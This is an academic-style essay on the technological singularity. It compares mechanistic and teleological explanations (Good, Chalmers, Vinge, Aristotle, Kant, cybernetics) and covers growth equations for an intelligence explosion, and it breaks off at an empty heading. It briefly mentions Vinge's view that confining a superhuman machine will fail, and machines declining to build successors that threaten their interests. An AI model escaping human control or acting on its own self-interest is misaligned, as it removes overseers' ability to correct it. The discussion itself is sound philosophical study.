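# Mechanism and purpose in explaining the technological singularity, and in predicting what AI will do to humanity

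## The singularity hypothesis and the dispute over how to explain it

The singularity hypothesis holds that once AI systems can improve AI, machine intelligence will rise very quickly to far beyond the human level, and that this will mark a break in human history. The rise is called an "intelligence explosion". The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as density does at the centre of a black hole. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, traces the word's present use to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that von Neumann saw technical progress approaching a point beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

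Most of the argument since then has been about whether and when this will happen. Writers also disagree, less prominently, about what kind of explanation the forecast needs. Some reason only from causes, such as feedback, research effort and computing power. Others think a forecast must also include the purposes of the machines or the people who build them, or even a purpose belonging to evolution or the universe.

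### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines". He had no doubt that this would set off an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else after building the first such machine. Good (1962) had sketched an earlier version of the idea, starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, people build one that matches a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They then educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical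 machine.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument in Good's 1965 passage into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at the human level. The second is that soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

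All of this concerns what the machines *can* do. Good moves from "could design" to "there would then unquestionably be" within one sentence. That step needs a further assumption, and Chalmers handles it by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, but the people or the machines might also simply not want to continue. In a footnote he states the assumption that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances.

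That footnote contains much of the dispute over causes and purposes. Some readers will treat motivation as a background condition, like the electricity supply. Others will object that motivation is exactly what we need to know about a machine that powerful, and that it enters the argument only as an assumption.

### What counts as a singularity

When Eden and his co-editors collected their essays, they found that accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, consequences and timescale, and even about whether the superior intelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. All of the accounts included acceleration, meaning a rising rate of growth in some quantity, and discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. The editors took the two together as necessary and sufficient for a singularity hypothesis.

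Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adopts this definition but treats the quantity as a separate component. A singularity hypothesis then has three components: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in history. Separating out the quantity is useful because authors have measured very different things, including computations per second per dollar and the total output of goods and services. In the version that descends from Good, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. Thorstad describes the discontinuity as a point beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with those systems. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, added superintelligence to the definition, explaining that the earlier wording had taken it for granted.

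None of these components mentions a goal. The definition leaves open what kind of explanation the growth has, which is convenient for comparing explanations.

The word "singularity" has also picked up senses that have little to do with Good's idea. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses. In one, the singularity is the moment when technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is roughly the opposite of what most people mean. Chalmers distinguishes three senses. In the loose sense, the singularity is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

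The strict sense rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Sandberg also complains that the mathematical term "singularity" has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. They shouldn't dismiss it for that reason, because Good's argument allows for a limit on progress, as long as machines can keep building better machines until they far surpass people.

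The loose sense has the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. Technology could change very fast without any machine designing its successor. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described one long exponential curve with no single tipping point. His description could be true without settling whether Good's explosion, with its break in history, is happening.

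### Vinge's horizon

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) calls the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers, whose job was to write specific stories about what technology might do, had been the first to face this difficulty of prediction. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future".

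Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI safety, restates this as an argument. Only someone who plays chess as well as Deep Blue can predict where it will move, and only a mind as intelligent as a superhuman one can predict what it will do next, so the future after such a mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable. He presents this as the strong claim of one school of singularity thought and notes that it conflicts with the strong claims of the others. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The forecaster is also assuming that this mind will not speed up progress.

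Vinge's own position was less absolute. His essay predicts that progress will speed up after the singularity, that confining a superhuman machine will not work, and that competition will favour unrestricted machines over ones with strict built-in safety rules. He seems to have thought that only the particulars could not be predicted. Good made a similar distinction. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks rather accurate now. But he would not guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

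If Good and Vinge are right, a forecaster cannot write down the inner workings of those later machines, which makes it hard to predict their behaviour from their mechanism. Predicting it from their goals may still be possible.

### Four questions inside one forecast

People who say that they expect the singularity, or that they don't, are usually answering several questions at once. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, splits the expert forecasts into six nested questions, which run from whether a superintelligent machine is possible to how people would relate to such machines. Four are enough to sort out the role of purposes:

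1. Does an intelligence explosion happen?
2. How fast does it go?
3. What do the resulting AI systems do?
4. What becomes of human beings?

Public debate tends to jump to whether advanced AI will transform society for better or worse. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that this routinely overlooks the logically prior question of whether advanced AI will transform society at all. Their example is the 2023 open statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The UN Secretary-General treated it as the view of the experts, although experts were divided on both questions.

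Conversely, knowing how fast the explosion will happen wouldn't tell us whether humanity will survive it. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad summarises, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before month 18. Good described the machine as humanity's last invention only on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. Even if Bostrom's model is exactly right, a docile machine and an uncontrollable one could both follow its curve, which plots only intelligence against time.

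This doesn't yet prove that the explanation needs to include purposes. It might instead need more causal detail about how engineers train the machine, what it has access to, and who can switch it off.

### Causes alone, or purposes too

The argument for explaining the singularity by causes rather than purposes is that whatever an AI system does results from its hardware, its program and its inputs, and what its builders do has causes as well. Someone who knew all these causes could in principle explain how each machine led to the next without needing to mention a purpose. If a machine has a goal, that goal is a state of its circuitry and so is already among the causes. Nobody knows all the causes, but a forecaster can model how a few important quantities affect one another's growth. Most of the models in Sandberg's survey are of this type. Population, capital, knowledge and technology increase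 one another, and the equations have no term for what anyone is trying to achieve.

Those who think purposes are indispensable argue that forecasters have no causal account of these machines' behaviour, though one may be possible in principle. The machines do not exist, so nobody can inspect their circuits, and if Good is right about the later generations, nobody now could guess their design. But the link between a goal and the means to it might hold across many different designs. A forecaster who knows that a system is capable and what its goal is can predict a little about what it will do without knowing how it works.

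This position has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version holds that we may be able to predict from causes whether an explosion happens and how fast, but that such a forecast is incomplete because it doesn't cover what the systems do or what happens to people. The ambitious version holds that no forecast is possible without considering purposes, because an explosion happens only if somebody, human or machine, wants the next machine.

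*Mechanism and purpose* (2011) gives the purpose side some philosophical support, though it is about explanation in natural science, not AI. A teleological explanation accounts for a thing by the end it serves. In *Teleology*, Tugby gives the example of a knife that is sharp because its function is to cut. *Mechanism and purpose* argues that teleological and mechanistic explanations have the same structure. A mechanistic explanation relies on a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, and a teleological one relies on a stable relation between a goal and the means to it. The paper also argues that each kind of explanation is complete and that neither can replace the other "without explanatory loss".

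A defender of causal explanation can accept nearly all of that. If the mechanistic explanation is complete, omitting purpose doesn't make it incomplete, and a forecast can lose some explanatory value and still come true. To show that a forecast needs a purpose, one would have to show that leaving the purpose out makes the predictions worse.

It also matters whose purpose is meant, which the word "teleological" tends to blur. Fisher and Severini apply it to Vinge's conviction that the singularity is inevitable, but inevitable events, such as eclipses, need not serve a purpose. Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that if one country outlaws it, another will get there first. The only purposes in that explanation are those of people competing with one another. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the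 singularity, went much further and wrote of it as humanity's destiny.

These arguments belong to different literatures, and their authors seldom answer one another. Philosophers of science ask whether purposes can explain anything that causes don't. Growth modellers argue over rates of return. AI safety researchers study what goals a machine might have, and Eden reports that nearly all careful accounts locate the danger in machines that are indifferent to people rather than ones that hate them. Theology enters the debate through Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit whom Eden and colleagues count among the forerunners of the idea, and through critics who call the singularity a religious notion. Some opponents did respond to each other in the 2012 volume, which printed a short reply after nearly every essay. Vinge replied to the essay "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", whose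 title means that the belief is a matter of faith.

Good took both sides of the dispute in one paper. In an aside quoted by the quotation archive organism.earth, he suggests that, metaphysically, one might consider that "the function of evolution is the attainment of understanding". He put an exclamation mark after it, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

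## Mechanism and four kinds of purpose

When Good suggested that evolution might have a function, he could have meant that somebody intends it to produce understanding, that it tends toward understanding by itself, or that the understanding it produced is useful. Philosophers and biologists have long tried to separate such meanings, mostly to find out how a heart or a tooth can be "for" something if nobody designed it. Their distinctions also apply to machines and the companies that build them. Without these distinctions, it is hard to say what a purely causal forecast of the singularity leaves out.

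### Explaining by mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. One of the paper's examples is a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second cell. The binding changes the second cell's voltage. Explaining the signal means describing these steps and showing how each one produces the next.

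A complete explanation of this type describes the activity that leads from each stage to the next. If nobody can describe one of these steps, the result is partly unexplained. By that standard, many growth models of the singularity are only outlines of mechanisms. An equation may relate more researchers to faster progress, but it doesn't describe what the researchers do to speed it up.

For Machamer and colleagues, a mechanism need not consist of parts that push and pull on each other, as in clockwork. They worked out their account for molecular biology and neurobiology, and leave open whether it fits social processes. An intelligence explosion would be partly a social process, because it would involve companies and engineers as well as chips and programs. It would also happen only once, whereas a mechanism in their sense works in much the same way each time. If the explosion can be described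 as a mechanism, the regularity is probably in the repeated step, in which one AI system helps to build the next.

A mechanistic explanation can mention functions without mentioning purposes. For Machamer and colleagues, the function of a part is the role it plays in a mechanism. The heart, for example, helps to deliver oxygen by pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers associate this approach mainly with Robert Cummins, and it applies just as well to the pistons in a car engine or to what a part of the body contributes to a disease. We can know what a part contributes without knowing why it exists or whether anyone aims at the result.

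### Aristotle's final cause

Teleological explanation goes back to Aristotle, who thought we know a thing only when we know its cause, meaning the answer to a "why?" question. He distinguished four kinds of answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains through the example of a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause, and the shape it takes on is the formal cause. The art of bronze-casting, which produces the statue, is the efficient cause. The final cause is the finished statue, which is what the work is for. Without mentioning the statue, we can't explain why somebody makes a model, prepares a mould or melts the bronze.

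Aristotle picked the art of casting as the efficient cause, rather than the sculptor who practises it, so that this explanation would work without anybody's beliefs or desires. He wanted to explain nature in the same way, and he did not suppose that nature has beliefs or desires.

Aristotle's main argument for final causes in nature compares rain with teeth. Rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water. It may help the corn or spoil the harvest, but it doesn't fall in order to do either. An opponent might say that teeth likewise grow sharp in front and broad at the back for purely material reasons, and that this lets the animal eat and survive only by coincidence. Aristotle answered that coincidence can't explain something that happens regularly. Teeth nearly always grow in the arrangement the animal needs, so he concluded that the need and the growth must be connected.

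This is an argument to the best available explanation, so its strength depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Darwin later supplied a much better alternative. Animals whose teeth suited their food left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the teeth. Aristotle's imaginary opponent had already pointed out that animals with badly arranged teeth die, but he didn't explain how inheritance could make a lucky arrangement regular.

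The other difficulty with final causes is that they would have to act before they exist. A statue that doesn't exist yet can't move anyone's hands, and chewing can't make teeth grow before there are teeth to chew with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*, we normally assume that causes come before their effects, so firmly that we have trouble imagining anything else. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed this difficulty among four reasons biologists distrust talk of purposes. The other three were that such talk seems to require a special life force, seems to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none.

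Modern accounts of purpose meant to escape the objection all attribute the apparent effects of a future end to something in the past or present. This cause differs between accounts, which gives a convenient way to sort purposes into kinds.

### Agent purpose

An agent purpose is a goal that someone represents and acts on. For example, a driver leaves the motorway at a certain exit because she is going to the airport. Her present plan and her belief that this exit leads to the terminal cause the turn. Her arrival can't cause it, because it lies in the future, and the plan would still explain the turn if she broke down on the way and never arrived. Organisations can have agent purposes too, as when a company adopts a plan to build a data centre, and AI systems might as well.

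Immanuel Kant's definition of a purpose fits this case well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that, for Kant, a purpose is an object whose concept is a cause of the object. A carpenter has the idea of a table before the table exists, and the idea helps to bring the table about, so the cause comes before its effect.

Plato used a case of this kind to argue that bodily causes are not enough. *Teleology Past and Present* (Wattles, 2006) retells the scene from the *Phaedo* in which Socrates, awaiting execution, considers why he is sitting in prison. Someone could answer by describing his bones and sinews. Socrates grants that he couldn't sit there without them, but says that the real cause is his decision not to escape. A defender of mechanism can reply, as with the machine's goal, that the decision is a state of Socrates' brain, so a description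 that included his brain would include the decision, although a reader might not recognise it there.

Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, identifies a weakness in explanations by agent purpose. If we explain a thing by its designer's intention, we take that intention for granted and still have to explain how the designer's mind produced it. This rarely bothers anyone when the designer is human, because we have a lifetime of practice working out what other people intend. With a new kind of machine, we would first have to find out whether it represents goals at all.

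### Selected function

The heart's function is to pump blood. The nose holds up spectacles, but that isn't its function. To tell such cases apart, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. Holding up spectacles isn't why people have noses.

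An animal has a heart today because the pumping of earlier hearts kept its ancestors alive long enough to breed, so "because it does Z" doesn't require an effect to cause its own cause. Twenty years after Wright's article, Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that the article had decisively changed the direction of the debate, and that much of what philosophers had written since was a refinement of it.

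Wright's definition needed refining because it counts too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas escaping from a cracked hose and passes out from it before he can mend the crack. The crack is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the crack is there, yet it would be odd to call releasing gas the crack's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by defining a trait's function as whatever it did in past generations that led natural selection to keep it. Critics replied that William Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so natural selection can't be part of what the word "function" means. Millikan answered that she was defining a theoretical term for modern biology, not analysing the word's ordinary meaning.

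An account based on past selection can make sense of malfunction. A heart with a hole in its wall may not circulate enough blood to keep its owner alive, but pumping is still what hearts are for, and this heart does it badly. On Cummins's account, the damaged heart just lacks the function. But a selected function is a fact about the past, which limits its use to forecasters. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. Someone who knew only the first function would have had a poor idea of what feathers would later do.

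Biologists often use the word "teleonomy" when discussing selected function. Colin Pittendrigh coined it in 1958 so that biologists could describe organisms as goal-directed without seeming to endorse Aristotle's final causes. The term doesn't exactly match selected function, because Pittendrigh took his inspiration from work on feedback in machines. Jacques Monod later separated two questions that the term combines. Feedback explains how an organism behaves in a goal-directed way, and natural selection explains why organisms with such feedback exist.

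### Feedback-directed behaviour

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Mammals and birds keep their body temperature steady in a broadly similar way. A thermostat did not evolve by natural selection and doesn't think about warmth, but it corrects departures from a target. In 1943 a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer argued that this kind of correction is enough to call behaviour purposeful.

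Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify an object's behaviour only by its inputs and outputs, ignoring what is inside it. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. Some machines, they argue, are not purposeful in this sense. Someone designed the clock for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any particular final state. People build roulette wheels precisely so that they will have no goal. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, whatever its makers had in mind. The choice of a weapon as an example reflects the paper's origins. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where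 an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

In this kind of feedback, the remaining error controls the behaviour. The torpedo steers left because the target is now to the left of its course. The error already exists, so the future hit doesn't have to cause anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purpose had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had defined it to involve a cause that comes after its effect. They thought scientists had been right to reject such causes, but had rejected a useful concept along with them. They also thought a teleological system, in their sense, could be as deterministic as any other.

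They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and their definition leaves it largely unclear whose purpose is involved. A thermostat keeps its own sensor at the set temperature, while the householder wants a comfortable room. If someone mounts the sensor above a radiator, the device will regulate the air around the sensor well while the rest of the room stays cold. The device's feedback-directed behaviour and its owner's agent purpose usually coincide because someone has worked to align them.

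### Cosmic purpose

A couple who met by missing the same train may say that it was meant to be. Taken literally, this attributes a purpose to the course of events itself, though most people who say it probably don't mean it as a theory. Some philosophers and theologians have believed in such a purpose. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the universe as good as he can, following an eternal model. Plato allows that matter works by necessity, but he treats material causes as helpers that the craftsman uses for his own ends.

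A full causal account of the world would include agent purposes, selected functions and feedback-directed behaviour. It would list the driver's plan, the survival of animals with good hearts, and the torpedo's error signal, and it would be complete even if it did not label any of them as purposes.

Whether a cosmic purpose fits with a mechanistic explanation depends on how the purpose is supposed to work. If a creator set up the laws of nature and let them run, a causal account of everything inside the universe could be complete, and a forecaster who knew the laws would gain nothing by also knowing the purpose. Wattles says that many people in the seventeenth century understood the newly discovered laws in roughly this way, as the creator's dependable method of governing. But the purpose might instead steer events along the way. According to Wattles, the theologian Holmes Rolston holds that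 evolution needed enormous amounts of new information, that this information can't have come from nowhere, and that a divine principle oversees the process. If Rolston is right, an account that mentions only ordinary causes is incomplete.

A third version has no creator. The end itself draws history or the universe towards it. No earlier plan, past selection or present error signal acts as the cause, so this version faces the old objection that a future end cannot cause earlier events. Its defenders need either to accept backward causation or to find some present law or tendency that moves things towards the end.

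### Persistence and plasticity

The usual test for goal-directedness has two parts. A thing shows persistence if it reaches the same end after a disturbance, and plasticity if it can reach that end by different routes. The driver passes both easily. If an accident closes the motorway, she takes the back roads, and if her car breaks down, she calls a taxi. A homing missile also passes, within narrower limits. It steers back when a gust pushes it off course, turns when the aircraft turns, and can approach from above or from the side.

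But a marble in a bowl seems to pass as well, and few people would conclude that it has a goal. It rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it, and returns if we nudge it away. If we tilt the bowl, the marble moves to the new lowest point.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because they allow purposeful behaviour only when the object is itself the source of the energy, and the marble's energy comes from gravity and from whoever lifted it. The same rule excludes a soaring bird. They list soaring flight among their examples of passive behaviour because the bird uses the energy of the air, but a vulture that glides down to a carcass surely has a goal.

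Ernest Nagel's solution was to require that the quantities involved be able to vary independently. In the missile, any combination of target position and fin angle is possible, and the control circuit links the two, so if someone cuts a wire the fins stop responding. In the bowl, the slope at each point fixes the force on the marble, so there is no link to cut. Other philosophers have instead widened the idea of a goal. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock hold that a system is goal-directed when a larger field around it directs its behaviour without fully determining it, as a chemical gradient guides the cells of an embryo. They intend this to cover non-living things too. Critics call the account too permissive, and it is hard to see how it would exclude the marble.

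For forecasting, whether the marble "really" has a goal may matter less than whether assuming one helps us predict what it will do. If we glue a ridge across the inside of the bowl, the marble stops behind it. We could have predicted this from the slope, but not by assuming that the marble's goal is to reach the bottom. The causal explanation is so short that adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction. With a missile whose circuits we can't inspect, knowing the target would help us a great deal in predicting its path.

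A runaway nuclear chain reaction fails the test outright. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Suppose the number of neutrons doubles in each generation, from 100 to 200, 400 and then 800. If something absorbs half of them at the start, the series runs 50, 100, 200, 400. Nothing brings the reaction back to its earlier path, and the difference between the two series grows from 50 to 400. The reaction does end when the fuel runs out or blows itself apart, but it doesn't adjust its course to reach that end.

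This is the difference between positive and negative feedback. Positive feedback adds to a change already under way, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Negative feedback counteracts departures from a target. If a controller removes half of the remaining error at each step, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1.

Having a target doesn't guarantee reaching it. A controller that overcorrects strongly enough makes its error grow. If it applies two and a half times the needed correction, an error of 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. His purpose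 is clear, but predicting from it where the water will end up gives the wrong answer.

An intelligence explosion as Good described it is positive feedback, and the process as a whole does not correct towards any particular level of intelligence. There could still be many purposes within it. A bank run is also positive feedback, because each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing. The run has no goal, even though every depositor in it is trying to get their money out.

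### Judging things as if they had purposes

All of this assumes that we can find out whether a thing has a purpose. Kant doubted that we can in the case of living things. His *Critique of Judgment* (1790, §§75-77) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced a certain thing, and we would have to prove this about the thing itself. The second is that human minds can understand how the thing is possible only by thinking of it as the product of such a cause.

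Kant accepted the second claim for organisms. A tree grows, repairs itself and produces other trees, and each of its parts depends on the rest, as when the leaves feed the branches that produce them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design and autonomy* explains why he found this hard to fit into mechanical causation, in which the state of a whole depends on the earlier state of its parts. In an organism, the whole also seems to determine the parts. We can understand this only by analogy with design, where somebody starts with an idea of the whole and makes the parts to fit it.

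Kant also insisted that the analogy proves nothing about where organisms come from. In his terms, the idea of purpose is a "regulative" principle, which we use to guide research, and not a "constitutive" one, which would describe what the object is. We add purposes to nature in thought rather than observing them there. A mind greater than ours might see how mechanism alone could produce a tree, and we aren't entitled to rule this out. Wattles notes that scientists should meanwhile explain as much as they can mechanically.

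Kant then called it absurd to hope that another Newton would ever explain how natural laws, without intention, produce even a blade of grass. Darwin's theory, published 69 years later, doesn't explain how life began, but it does explain how organisms came to look designed when nobody had designed them. So Kant may have mistaken the limits of eighteenth-century biology for the limits of the human mind, and people who now say that we can understand advanced AI only through its goals could be making the same mistake about present-day computer science. His distinction is still useful, though. Biologists still find it hard to do without talk of functions, and engineers can find it useful to treat a machine as if it had goals without deciding whether it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls treating a machine this way the "intentional stance".

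### Three meanings of "needed"

The claim that we need purposes to explain the singularity could mean any of three things. It could mean that purposes are part of reality, so a description of the world without them would be false or incomplete. Plato thought this about the universe, and nearly everyone thinks it about the driver. It could also mean that people can't understand certain events without the idea of purpose. Kant thought this about organisms, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called purpose necessary for understanding certain kinds of behaviour. Or it could mean that forecasts get worse in practice if we leave purposes out.

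These claims can be true or false independently. The driver's goal is real, but a traffic engineer can ignore it and predict Friday's motorway traffic by counting the cars on previous Fridays. To predict where this particular driver will go when the police close the road, we should know that the driver is trying to reach the airport. The patient with the glass of water also has a real purpose, and we need to know it to understand what he is trying to do, but we would predict the spill better from the state of his cerebellum.

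Something can predict an event without explaining it. The standard example is a barometer. A falling reading is a good predictor of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm. People can also explain events they can't predict. Geologists can explain an earthquake by the strain that built up along a fault, but they can't say in advance which day it will happen.

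The barometer example is therefore a problem for both sides of the dispute over the singularity. Getting good forecasts by treating an AI system as though it had goals doesn't prove that the goals are real or that they explain what the system does. And a mechanistic explanation that exists only in principle is no more use to a forecaster than the physics of the atmosphere is to a sailor who has only a barometer.

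Predicting from a sign is also risky because the link between the sign and the event may break when conditions change. If you carry a barometer up a hill, the reading falls even though no storm is coming. A person who knows only that low readings mean rain will wrongly expect rain, a mistake that understanding air pressure would prevent. Forecasters could make the same kind of mistake if they extend a growth curve to machines far more capable than today's, or infer those machines' goals from how present systems behave.

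## The intelligence explosion as a causal feedback loop

Good's argument describes a positive feedback loop in which better machines build better machines. Chalmers restated it as premises that a critic can deny one at a time, and economists and computer scientists have expressed it in equations. Together, these are the clearest form of the causal case for an intelligence explosion. If purposes are missing from that case, it should be possible to find where.

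### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers offers two arguments for his first premise, that there will be AI at the human level. The first relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The brain appears to be a machine made of parts that follow physical laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine. A simulated brain that behaved as a person does would be human-level AI. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. To avoid disputes about consciousness, Chalmers counts only behaviour as intelligence. A machine that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it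 had a mind.

The second premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. It depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because if a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, its designers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

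The third premise, that AI far beyond the human level will soon follow, needs the most support. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, machines can keep building better machines forever without an explosion, because intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

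Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most serious obstacle of this type, though he doubts that they will prevent an explosion. He notes that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that ability can have high returns at the human level. It is weaker evidence about the fortieth generation of machines, which will be looking for improvements that the previous 39 generations missed. But the thesis only has to hold for some type of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to far exceed human ability.

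### Where motivation enters

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Self-amplification is the growth just described. Correlation means that the growing ability brings other important abilities with it. Manifestation means that the systems use their ability to build successors. Motivation affects whether they do.

In the formal argument, manifestation is true by definition, because each premise assumes there are no defeaters to prevent it. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters arise when somebody doesn't want the next system built. People might lose interest in building it, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline to build it, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they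 are intelligent enough to see that a successor would be against their interests.

He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, although he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that disinclination is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, but doesn't think it very likely to do so. Both defend the causal argument, and both think that what people or machines want is the most likely reason for it to fail.

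Chalmers also considers the reply that reluctance in most machines wouldn't matter if just one of them greatly valued creating more intelligent successors. He thinks this may be correct if that machine is the first to exceed human intelligence. If it comes later, other machines might be able to control it and block the path to a singularity. The reply may save the forecast, but only by adding a machine with a particular goal, so anyone who relies on it partly accepts the view that forecasts need purposes.

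Growth modellers usually set all this aside. They assume that each system does help to build the next and ask what happens to capability.

### The growth equation

In the standard model, the rate at which capability grows depends on its current level. Capability, A, grows at the rate kA^r, where the constant k sets the overall speed and the exponent r determines how much faster a more capable AI improves. Doubling A multiplies the rate of growth by 2^r, which is about 1.4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1, and about 2.8 when r is 1.5.

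Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1 per year. The solutions after t years are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5. They give these values:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 3 years | 6.25 | 20.1 | no value |

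The three curves look similar at first, and after a year the fastest is less than twice as high as the slowest. They differ in how long each doubling takes. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 302 days and the second about 428. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 253 days, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 1.5, the doublings take about 214 days, then 151, then 107, each about 29% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into two years.

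Real growth is unlikely to follow such a neat formula. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) states the condition as an inequality, which allows for some irregularity. If capability always grows at least as fast as kA^r, with r above 1, it becomes infinite within a calculable time, which is two years with the numbers above. If r is 1 or less and k stays within some limit, capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

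The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modellers who use an equation with r above 1 are claiming only that it fits some stretch of the growth better than an exponential would. That stretch could be brief and still cover a huge range of capability. In the table, for example, A goes from 16 to 400 in less than five months.

### What determines r

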